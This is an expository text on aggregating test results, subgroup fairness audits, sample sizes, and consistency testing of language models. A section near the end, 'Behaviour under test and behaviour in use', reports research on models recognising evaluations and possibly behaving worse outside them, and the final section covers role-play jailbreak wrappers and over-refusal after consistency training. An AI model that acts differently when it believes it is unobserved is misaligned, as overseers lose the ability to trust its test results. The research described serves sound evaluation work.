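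Database researchers have a general way to classify such measures by the size of the summary they need. Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*, distinguish three kinds of *aggregate*, meaning a function that turns a set of values into one result:

- A *distributive* aggregate can be computed from its own regional results. The overall maximum is the largest of the regional maxima, and the overall count is the sum of the regional counts.
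- An *algebraic* aggregate needs a fixed number of figures from each region. A mean needs the sum and the count, and a standard deviation also needs the sum of the squares.
- A *holistic* aggregate has no summary of fixed size. Examples are the median and the most frequent value.

The verdict on a single-input property is distributive, since the system passes exactly when every region passes. The demographic parity gap is algebraic, because it can be computed from four figures per region.

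The median is different because the number of values and the median in each region don't determine the overall median. Suppose one region has response times of 1, 5 and 6 seconds and another has 7, 8 and 9. The overall median is 6.5. If we replace the 6 with 100, the first region still has three values and a median of 5, but the overall median rises to 7.5. Adding a few more figures to the summary wouldn't help in general, because any value from the first region can fall in the middle of the combined list if the other region has enough very short or very long times. A summary that always gives the right median must therefore preserve every value.

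Computing the exact median requires the full list of response times, but in practice this matters less than it might seem. Gray and colleagues observe that people usually approximate medians by statistical methods. A requirement that more than half of all responses take at most 2 seconds, which also keeps the median within 2 seconds, can be checked with two counts from each region: the number of responses that took at most 2 seconds and the number of all responses. The requirement holds if the first count, summed across regions, is more than half the sum of the second.

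| Requirement | What each region reports | Does passing everywhere imply passing overall? |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | People and positive decisions for each group | No |
| Equalized odds | The same, separately for each true outcome | No |
| Calibration | People and positive outcomes for each group and score | Yes |
| Mean at most a fixed limit | Sum and count | Yes |
| More than half of the values within a fixed limit | Values within the limit and count | Yes |

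Corrections can require more data than the original calculation. If a hospital deletes a patient's record, it can subtract that patient's values from its counts and sums. But if the record held the largest value, the hospital must search all the remaining records for the new maximum. Gray and colleagues therefore classify the maximum as distributive when records are added but holistic when they are deleted.

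### When real traffic differs from test traffic

Regional figures have another advantage over a single total, because they can be reused when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose testers send 900 English and 100 Spanish messages to a help line. It answers 9 of the English messages wrongly, or 1%, and 10 of the Spanish ones, or 10%. The overall failure rate in the test is 1.9%. If half of the real customers write in Spanish, the expected rate is

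0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

In general, if region i has failure rate fᵢ and receives share wᵢ of real traffic, the overall failure rate is Σwᵢfᵢ. Freedman and colleagues used the same formula when they gave men and women at Berkeley the same department weights. The new rate can be calculated without repeating the tests if the results were recorded by language, but not from the 1.9% total alone.

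The highest regional failure rate is an upper limit on the overall rate, even if the mix of traffic is unknown. The help line will fail on at most 10% of messages, whatever languages its customers use. Parity, however, can be lost when the mix changes. The lender that accepts 60% of A and 40% of B at one branch, and the reverse at the other, accepts both groups at the same overall rate if each group divides evenly between the branches. If three quarters of both groups go to the first branch, the lender accepts 55% of A and 45% of B, even though neither branch has changed how it decides.

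Reweighting also makes the overall rate more uncertain when it gives more weight to a region with few tests. With 10 failures in 100 messages, the true Spanish failure rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 17%. That range hardly affected the total when Spanish made up a tenth of the messages, but if Spanish is half of the traffic, the overall rate could be from about 3% to 9%. Department A had a similar influence at Berkeley, where the decisions on 108 women determined which sex had the higher admission rate after reweighting. Testers who expect the traffic to change should therefore test more in the regions that may grow.

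If a region has no tests, the formula gives only a range for the overall failure rate. For example, if 50% of messages are in English, 45% in Spanish and 5% in Portuguese, and nobody tested Portuguese, the overall rate lies between 5% and 10%. The formula also assumes that the messages within each region resemble those in the test. If the Spanish testers asked only simple questions and real customers ask difficult ones, changing the weight of Spanish cannot correct the estimate. The testers would have to divide the Spanish messages by difficulty and measure the failure rate for each part.

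## Subgroups and contexts that an overall average hides

A low overall failure rate can hide a much higher rate in a small region. Suppose a help line fails on 1% of all messages, and 5% of the messages are in Portuguese. It could be failing on up to 20% of the Portuguese messages, since 5% × 20% = 1%. If only 1% of the messages are in Portuguese, it could be failing on all of them. In general, if the overall failure rate is f, a region with a share w of the inputs can have a failure rate of up to f/w, so the smaller the region, the less the overall rate limits its failure rate.

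Comparisons between groups can be misleading even in large regions, as with the lender whose two branches had opposite biases that cancelled out. Biases can also cancel out across subgroups defined by people's attributes.

### Fair by sex and by race, but not by both

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A classifier accepts all the Black men and white women, and no one else:

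| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every Black woman even when an auditor finds no gap between men and women or between Black people and white people.

If all four combinations of sex and race have the same acceptance rate, each sex and each race has that rate too, because a larger group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the combinations within it. An auditor would therefore need to check only the finest combinations, but 20 yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations, and most of them would contain few people or none.

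Nor can an auditor demand equal treatment for every conceivable set of people. As Kearns and colleagues point out, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misjudged. They therefore choose a class G of groups that have a simple description, such as "women over 60 with a disability". For each group g in G, let α be its share of the population, and let β be the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The classifier is fair up to a tolerance γ if

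α × β ≤ γ for every group g in G.

In the example, Black women have α = 1/4 and β = 1/2, so the product is 0.125. For women as a whole, the product is 0.

The definition multiplies the gap between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate by α, the group's share of the population, because nobody can reliably measure the acceptance rate of a tiny group. This also makes the definition lenient towards small groups. If the overall acceptance rate is 50%, a classifier that rejects everyone in a group with 1% of the population scores only 0.005, the same as a gap of one percentage point for half the population.

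### Why it is hard to find the unfair group

Checking one given group is easy, but a rich class contains too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair group is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule in a given class that predicts yes-or-no labels at least slightly better than a coin toss ("weak"), even if no rule in the class predicts them well ("agnostic"). Here the labels are the classifier's decisions, and the rule may use only the protected attributes.

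The connection is easiest to see when the classifier accepts exactly half of all people. Suppose it accepts members of a group g at the rate 1/2 + β, and we guess that it accepts every member of g and rejects everyone else.

- Among members, who make up a share α of the population, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + β.
- To keep the overall rate at 1/2, the classifier must accept non-members at the rate 1/2 − αβ/(1 − α). The guess is therefore right for them with probability 1/2 + αβ/(1 − α).
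- Overall, the guess is right with probability 1/2 + 2αβ.

For Black men in the example, this is 1/2 + 2 × 1/8 = 3/4. The calculation also works in reverse, so any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance identifies a group with a gap.

Researchers had already shown that weak agnostic learning can be very hard. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can audit every population, even if G contains only combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

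This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often find good rules anyway. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for groups treated unfairly in a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes. If such a search finds a group, the auditor can prove a violation by measuring the gap, but if it finds no group, the classifier may still be unfair to one it missed.

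### Multicalibration

Calibration has the same weakness as parity, because a model can be calibrated for a group without being calibrated for its subgroups. Suppose half of a group will certainly repay a loan and the other half won't. A model that gives everyone a score of 50% is calibrated for the group but badly wrong about both halves. If the lender can use its data to tell the halves apart, the people who would repay have good reason to complain about their score.

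*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) therefore requires a model to be calibrated for every group in a large collection C, where groups may overlap. A model is *multicalibrated* with tolerance α if, in each group, people with any given score v have an average true probability within α of v. The definition allows exceptions for up to a share α of each group.

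Their algorithm for producing such a model works as follows:

1. Give everyone a score of 50%.
2. Look for a group in C and a narrow band of scores where the members' average score differs too much from their average outcome. Ignore sets with very few people.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference, and return to step 2. Stop when no such set is left.

The algorithm doesn't have to find the worst set each time, since correcting any faulty one will do.

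Suppose equal numbers of men and women live in the city and in the country. City women repay 90% of the time and everyone else 50%. The collection contains two groups, women and city residents. One possible run is:

| Correction | Men | Country women | City women | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Raise all women by 20 points | 50% | 70% | 70% | 0.02 |
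| Raise city residents who score 70% by 20 points | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.01 |
| Lower women who score 70% by 20 points | 50% | 50% | 90% | 0 |

The first correction makes the scores of country women worse, and the last one fixes them. Correcting one group can make the scores of an overlapping group worse, but the process still ends because every correction lowers the mean squared error, the average squared difference between people's scores and their true probabilities.

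To see this, take n people whose average true probability exceeds their average score by δ, and raise all their scores by δ. If person i has the true probability pᵢ and the score xᵢ, the sum of squared errors falls by

Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ)² − Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ − δ)² = 2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ².

If the set makes up a share s of the population, the mean squared error falls by sδ². The same holds when the scores are too high and δ is negative. Suppose we correct only errors above 10 points, in sets that contain at least 0.1% of the population. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by at least 0.001 × 0.1² = 0.00001. The mean squared error starts at no more than 0.25 and can't fall below 0, so the algorithm makes at most 25,000 corrections, however many groups the collection contains.

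In practice the algorithm has to estimate average outcomes from a sample. If it keeps making new estimates from the same people's data, it may fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with differential privacy, the same method of adding noise that protected the hospital's patients.

They also show that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, because a correction that changes the scores substantially also brings them closer to the truth. By contrast, forcing equal acceptance rates can make predictions worse. However, finding a set to correct is again as hard as weak agnostic learning. The method also takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it doesn't remove discrimination already in the data.

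According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the multicalibration error takes about eight times as many samples, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. The guarantee for the original algorithm implied a factor of 128. The extra samples are needed only if the number of groups grows as the permitted error shrinks, because a fixed collection of k groups divides the population into at most 2ᵏ cells, and a model can predict the average outcome in each. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), an auditor can need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² just to measure the error to within ε, even with unlimited computing power and a model that gives everyone the same score.

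### How many tests each region needs

Suppose testers want to show that a help line fails on fewer than 0.1% of messages, and none of their n randomly chosen test messages fails. As with the 459 robustness checks, a system that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all n tests with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, so the testers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995,

or about 3,000 messages. This supports a claim only about the total. A region with 1% of the traffic could still have a failure rate of almost 10%.

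Now suppose there are 100 regions and the testers want a separate verdict on each. If they run 3,000 tests per region, a region with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. If all 100 regions were that bad, about five would pass, and the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. To keep the chance of any wrong pass below 5%, the testers can use the union bound and allow each region a chance of 5%/100 = 0.05%. Each region then needs

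n ≥ ln 0.0005 / ln 0.999 ≈ 7,598

tests without a failure. That is about 7,600 per region and 760,000 in all. With 1,000 regions it would be about 9,900 per region, so the number per region grows slowly, but the total grows slightly faster than the number of regions.

Fewer tests are needed if the testers will accept the system only when all 100 regions are free of failures. Then 3,000 tests per region are enough, because any bad region would have to get through its own 3,000 tests without a failure. But a good system would almost never pass. If the true failure rate were 0.01% everywhere, ten times better than required, the 300,000 tests would produce about 30 failures. Even if each region were judged separately, a region with that failure rate would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one failure in 7,600 tests. Testers who want to pass such a region must allow a few failures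 and run more tests to compensate.

They also can't rely on ordinary traffic to supply the messages. If a region receives 0.1% of the traffic, they would have to sample about 7.6 million messages at random to get 7,600 from that region. Collecting or writing test messages specifically for that region is usually better.

The definition from Kearns and colleagues needs far less data, partly because it gives small groups a weaker guarantee. With d protected attributes there are about 2ᵈ groups, but a number of samples proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate all the products α × β to within ε. Overlapping groups share the same samples, and a large error in β for a small group barely changes the product because the weight α is small.

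### A gain on average and a loss in one context

Developers often train a language model to remove one kind of bias and then check that nothing else became worse. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) did this in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* with three small open models from 2023 and 2024, using BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one question, parents are choosing between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model must say who is a good teacher. Half the questions give enough information to decide, and the rest don't, so their right answer is "unknown" or something similar.

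The researchers trained the models only on questions about gender. Accuracy then rose for every other attribute in all three models, so the training appeared to have no harmful side effects. The results for questions about physical appearance look different when split by context:

| Model | All questions | Enough information | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +6.5 points | +25.1 | −11.0 |
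| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 points | +20.3 | −14.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 points | +8.8 | −2.4 |

Splitting the results by context alone would not have revealed the loss either, because average accuracy over all attributes rose by about 3 to 4 points on questions without enough information. As with race and sex, the problem appears only when the results are split by both context and attribute. Llama's accuracy on these questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability.

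A large gain on one half of the questions outweighs a loss on the other. Paraschou and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, but the explanation is simpler. The loss matters more if users mostly ask questions that the model can't answer from the information it has. It doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more prejudiced, because accuracy on these questions counts every answer other than "unknown" as wrong, whether or not it fits a stereotype.

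Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on BBQ questions that combine race with gender or with social class. They used two measures of unequal treatment. The first, the size-weighted gap of Kearns and colleagues, never exceeded 0.03. The second is the ratio of the highest subgroup rate of favourable answers to the lowest. On the race and gender questions with enough information to answer, this ratio was about 11 for Llama 3. It was infinite for the other five models, because at least one subgroup never received a favourable answer.

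Neither the size-weighted gap nor the ratio is very informative here. The benchmark combines 15 race labels with two genders, giving 30 subgroups. If these were equally large, the size-weighted gap could not exceed 1/30, or about 0.03, even if a model treated one subgroup completely differently from the rest. The ratio is too sensitive, since a single subgroup with few questions can make it infinite by chance.

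Accuracy also depended on whether the right answer fitted a stereotype, and a combined average would partly hide this. On the questions about race and class, all six models did better when the right answer fitted a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got 80% of those questions right, compared with 67% when the right answer contradicted a stereotype. On the questions about race and gender, five of the six models did better when the right answer contradicted the stereotype.

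### False alarms

Examining more subgroups also produces more false alarms. If a model treats 738 subgroups exactly like everyone else, and an auditor tests each one at the usual 5% threshold, about 37 will appear to be treated differently. A stricter threshold can solve this, as it did for the 100 regions. But an audit can also raise false alarms by making the wrong comparison.

*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal et al., 2026) examines a common criterion for *intersectional* bias, meaning bias against a combination of identities that goes beyond the bias against each one. The criterion flags a combination if the model's answers about it lie further from a reference point than its answers about either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points above the reference point on anxiety and Muslims 4 points above it on depression. If the two effects add up, the model's answers about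 Muslim women lie √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference point, so the criterion flags the combination even though it has no effect of its own.

Rahul and colleagues instead add up the effects of the separate identities and flag only departures from this sum. If there are none, testing one attribute at a time is enough, because an auditor can calculate the treatment of every combination from the results. In the classifier that accepted only Black men and white women, neither sex nor race has any effect alone, so all the differences in how it treats groups are departures from the sum.

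To compare the two criteria, the researchers built 150 datasets in which identities had separate effects but no combined ones. The standard criterion flagged an average of 66 of the 738 subgroups, all wrongly, while the stricter one flagged an average of 0.09. The false alarms arose mainly because the standard criterion's baseline is a shuffled version of the data in which identity has no effect at all, so it flags ordinary effects of a single identity as combined ones. With a better baseline, its false alarms almost disappeared, but it found only 32% of the combined effects that the researchers had planted, compared with 84% for the stricter criterion.

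Thirteen open models then rated 10,000 invented Indian people on questionnaires about personality and mental health. The standard criterion flagged 7.1% of the subgroups, or about 52 per model, and the stricter test flagged 3.0%, or about 22. Both flagged only about nine of the same subgroups per model. The standard criterion therefore missed more than half of what the stricter test found, partly because two opposing effects can hide a combined one.

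An auditor shouldn't assume that the other subgroups are treated fairly. The Muslim woman in the example is still 5 points from the reference point, and a disadvantage that is the sum of two others may do as much harm.

The stricter test also makes errors. When the researchers rounded the artificial answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, the test raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. When they repeated the audit with newly generated people, only about half of the flagged subgroups appeared again. The most consistent finding was a combined effect of gender identity and sexual orientation, which occurred in every model but was small on any one scale. For example, a typical model rated queer transgender people 0.28 points lower on a 21-point anxiety scale than the two separate effects predicted.

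The wide search also missed a combined effect of caste and class, because many combinations of the two contained too few people to test. The researchers therefore took individual descriptions and changed only the caste and class labels, from Brahmin and rich to Dalit and poor working class. They found the effect in 12 of the 13 models.

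## Language models asked the same thing in different words or settings

A language model can be equally accurate in every wording of a question and still contradict itself. Suppose we ask a model 100 questions, each in two wordings, and it gets 90 right in each wording. It is right in both wordings on 90 questions if it misses the same ten each time, but on only 80 if the two sets of mistakes have no overlap.

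### How much accuracy tells us about consistency

The range widens with more wordings. Let a₁, …, aₖ be the model's accuracy in each of k wordings. The model can't be right in every wording on more questions than it gets right in its worst wording. By the union bound, the share of questions it gets wrong in at least one wording is at most the sum of its separate error rates, 1 − aᵢ. Therefore

1 − Σ(1 − aᵢ) ≤ share right in every wording ≤ the smallest aᵢ.

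If the left side is negative, the lower limit is 0. With five wordings at 90% each, the share is between 50% and 90%. Out of 100 questions, it is 50% if the model misses questions 1 to 10 in the first wording, 11 to 20 in the second, and so on, and 90% if it misses the same ten in every wording. If its mistakes in different wordings were independent, the share would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

The share of questions on which the model gives the same answer to every wording is even less certain, because it includes questions the model always gets wrong in the same way. Here it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

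The requirement that a model give the same answer to every wording of a question compares only versions of the same question. It is local if each region contains all the versions of a question, because each comparison then stays within one region. Testers can also count the questions that pass in each region and add up the counts. But if each region contains a single wording, language or setting, the requirement is not local, for the same reason that separate tests in English and Spanish missed the fault in the help line. Adding an accuracy figure to each verdict doesn't solve this, because the figure doesn't identify which questions the model missed. Testers would have to keep every answer and compare them across regions, question by question.

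### Paraphrases and logical reformulations

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks, two with factual questions and two with math problems. A language model wrote several paraphrases of each question, and automatic filters removed those that were too close to the original wording or seemed to change the question's meaning. The tested models answered without random sampling, so any change in an answer should come from the change in wording.

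Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results for individual questions changed much more. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording. Scoring each question by its most common result across all wordings gave 38.4%, but it changed the result on 14% of the questions, with gains and losses almost cancelling out.

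The highest such figure for any model and benchmark was 23%, and up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting results. On the factual benchmarks, some of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and no answer, because the graders treated "not attempted" as a separate result. None of the 13 models is newer than spring 2025. Within one family, larger models were more consistent, and reasoning at length before answering also improved consistency.

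Gu and Chen (2026) included some newer models in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families, each with a base question and four logical reformulations. One base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that if it is raining the ground is wet. A reformulation is whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five questions right.

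| Model | Base question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini passed 60.3% of the families. The results for each type of reformulation imply 163 cases in which it got a reformulation or its base question wrong, including 80 with the contrapositive ("if the ground is not wet, it is not raining") and 54 with a double negation. The pass rate would have been 53% if every case had been in a different family, and 77% if the cases had overlapped as much as possible. In fact 139 families failed, so most of the mistakes were in different families.

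More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%, because two large changes cancelled out. The share of families that GPT-5.4 got entirely right rose from 50% to 94% on nested negations. That share fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", mainly because the model now wrongly answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions.

These questions come from templates, and people rarely stack negations in conversation, so the figures do not estimate how often users get contradictory answers. Recent models do better on more ordinary changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clinical cases in which the right treatment depends on what the patient values. On average, paraphrasing those values changed the decision in fewer than 9% of trials. Repeating the original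 wording changed it in 3%, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Reversing the patient's preference changed the decision far more often, so the models were not just ignoring the preference.

Differences between languages have also become small in the best models. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models to vote yes or no on the same proposals in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. A model can have similar totals in every language and still answer individual proposals differently. DeepSeek voted yes on 54% to 60% of the proposals in each language, but its answers conflicted on 19% of them. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) compared 30 models on trivia in six languages and found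 that larger models were more accurate, though several with over 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others.

### Adding irrelevant context

Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, leave the question unchanged and put an irrelevant sentence on a similar topic in front of it. For example, they begin an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace with a sentence about tourists at an ancient castle. For each question they collect 30 answers without an added sentence and 30 with various added sentences. *Cross-contextual consistency*, or C3, is then

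C3 = 1 − (distance between the two distributions of answers),

where the distance is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the added sentences have no effect on the answers, C3 is 1.

The tests covered 16 models on six benchmarks and another ten models on one of the six. Answers with a high C3 were more likely to be right, even though C3 is calculated without using the right answer. On arithmetic problems, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher C3 than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. The figure was 86% for a simpler score based on how often the model repeats its answer to an unchanged prompt. On high-school statistics questions, the figure for C3 was only 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

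C3 can miss some dependence on context because it averages over all the added sentences before comparing. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time without an added sentence, always after one added sentence, and never after another. The average over the two sentences is also one half, so C3 is 1, even though the added sentence completely determines the answer. Comparing the results for each sentence separately would reveal the dependence.

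### Changed meanings and consistent mistakes

A different answer to a reworded question is a fault only if the question still means the same thing. Wu, Jiang and Aragam point out that a paraphrase can keep nearly all of a question's words but change its meaning, for example by swapping who did something with who it was done to. Faghih and colleagues asked people to check about 1,250 of their paraphrases, and 92% to 98% passed, depending on the benchmark.

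Even a few bad paraphrases can matter when we compare whole sets of them. If 4% of paraphrases change the meaning and each question has five paraphrases, up to 20% of questions have at least one bad paraphrase. Bad paraphrases might have caused some of the conflicts Faghih and colleagues found, although they report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

A model can also be consistent and wrong. One that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent. Wu, Jiang and Aragam found many questions, especially in statistics, to which models give wrong answers that hardly change with context. Consistency testing can't find such errors without an answer key.

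A perfectly accurate model must be perfectly consistent. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a method may therefore improve consistency just by making more answers correct. To separate the two effects, it compares methods on pairs of answers that contain the same number of correct answers. If a new method makes the two answers agree more often even when both are wrong, better accuracy cannot explain the increase.

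### Factors that should not matter

Wording and language are factors that should not affect an answer. A system satisfies *noninterference* for a factor if changing only that factor never changes the output. Security researchers developed the idea to express the requirement that a program not reveal a secret, in which case the secret is the factor. Like robustness and individual fairness, noninterference is a property of pairs of inputs.

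*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an assistant that arranges meetings. The user allows the assistant to share when they are free, but not why they are busy. So the times it proposes may depend on which slots are free, but not on why a slot is taken. Suppose the assistant offers 10 o'clock when the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock when it is a confidential job interview. Both times are free and both messages are harmless, but someone who knows the pattern can learn about the interview from the time offered.

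If a tester groups calendars by the reason for the appointment, the assistant passes in both groups, because it always offers 10 o'clock in one and 11 o'clock in the other. To find the fault, the tester has to group all calendars with the same free slots and compare the proposals within each group. A check that uses only one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind, because each run could also have come from a system that obeys the rule.

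Pandey and colleagues also tried this with nine language models as judges. When the judges saw the assistant's actions one at a time, eight never objected in 30 trials, and the ninth objected in three. When they saw both runs together, eight recognised the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick recognised it in 17.

One way to prevent the problem is to give the component that writes the proposal only the list of free slots. But then the assistant can't use the reasons for legitimate purposes either, such as leaving extra time after a medical appointment.

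The tester also has to decide which differences in the output count. In 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues kept the free slots fixed and varied the reason. Their first analysis reported a leak only because a program counted a particular word and the phrasing of the outputs happened to differ, although the times offered were identical. After correcting this, they found no leaks, which shows with 95% confidence that the leak rate in such trials is below 3.7%.

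### Why randomness makes comparisons expensive

If the assistant is deterministic, two runs can prove a violation. If it answers partly at random, two runs may differ by chance, so we have to compare how often it gives each answer.

Suppose it offers 10 o'clock in about half of all runs, but the reason for the appointment changes this rate by ε. We run it n times with each reason and compare the two observed rates. The difference between them has a standard error of about √(0.5/n). For the true difference to be at least two standard errors, we need

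ε ≥ 2√(0.5/n), or n ≥ 2/ε².

Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points takes 200 runs with each reason, 5 points takes 800, and 1 point takes 20,000. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. With these numbers, a test would still miss the difference about half the time by chance, so a reliable test needs roughly twice as many runs.

C3 uses 30 answers per condition, for which the same formula gives about 26 points on a single question. Averages over many questions are more precise. The margin of error in CRTBench follows the same rule. Gu and Chen give it as 5.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3%, so halving it would take 1,400 families instead of 350.

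Fewer runs are enough to detect a difference if the behaviour almost never occurs in one of the two conditions. If the assistant never mentions an interview when there is none, and mentions it in 1% of runs when there is one, about 300 runs with an interview will very probably include at least one mention. But no finite number of runs can prove that two distributions are exactly equal.

### Behaviour under test and behaviour in use

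Safety testing relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Tests and real use form two regions, and before release the testers see only one. A model that behaves well in every test and badly in use would pass. More tests of the same kind can't reveal the bad behavior, because they also cover only the testing region.

To behave this way, a model must be able to tell tests from real use and act on the difference. If its inputs came from the same distribution in both settings, its outputs would too, and any kind of misbehaviour would be as common in tests as in use.

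Current models can often tell tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 records of model conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to 12 models and asked up to five questions about where it seemed to come from. Given one random record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could also separate test prompts from ordinary prompts using the internal activity of each of six models.

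These experiments measure whether a model can recognise a test, but the evidence is mixed on whether recognising one changes its behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising tests. According to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But checking whether a request is a test may also be one of the ways the model recognises misuse, in which case it would make the same check with real users.

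*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments that edit a model's written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. In one experiment, the edits changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on models with downloadable weights, the edits had at most a small effect on the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the ability to recognise a test and the tendency to act on that recognition vary independently, which may help explain the different results.

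Developers now qualify some of their results for this reason. In the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios, including one about blackmail, because the model had often remarked that it was in a test and Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model because that model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

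A model's remarks about being tested are easy to count. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model makes them during safety evaluations and in real traffic. It found similar rates, except in tests where users try to trick the model into breaking its rules. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the report says that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of the test.

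Testers can also make the two regions more alike. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) built tests that imitate real use and tried them on GPT-5.2. On three measures of test awareness, the model's results in these simulations were far closer to its results in real use than those from traditional tests were. After release, developers can sample real conversations and compare the rate of misbehaviour with the rate in tests, although detecting small differences again takes many samples.

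### Training for consistency

*Consistency training* tries to remove a model's dependence on factors that should not matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is a plain request, and the other wraps the same request in misleading text, such as a role-play that encourages the model to answer a dangerous question. The training has three steps:

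1. Record the model's answer to the plain request.
2. Keep the pair only if that answer is safe and the answer to the wrapped request is not.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the wrapped request.

The recorded answer has the same role as the fixed label in a check of local robustness.

On one set of harmful requests, this training reduced the share of successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two benchmarks of attacks and two of harmless requests, 5.7% of attacks succeeded after training, and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. With a variant that matches the model's internal activity instead of its answers, the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, but 38.1% of attacks succeeded.

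The second step is necessary because consistency training can spread bad behaviour as well as good. If the model answers the plain request unsafely, the training teaches it to answer unsafely with the misleading text too. Irpan and colleagues also note that people still have to choose the requests and the misleading text, so somebody has to foresee which factors might affect the model.

In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue that training on recorded answers leads models to memorise their surface form. In their method, the model writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at every step, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt scores each word. They measured how often models chose a wrong answer because the user had suggested it. The rate fell from 15.4% to 8.1% with their method and to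 11.2% with training on recorded answers. Training on recorded answers also damaged other abilities, in one case lowering a mathematics benchmark score by 28 points, and the new method largely avoided this damage. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends such training to four further kinds of failure.

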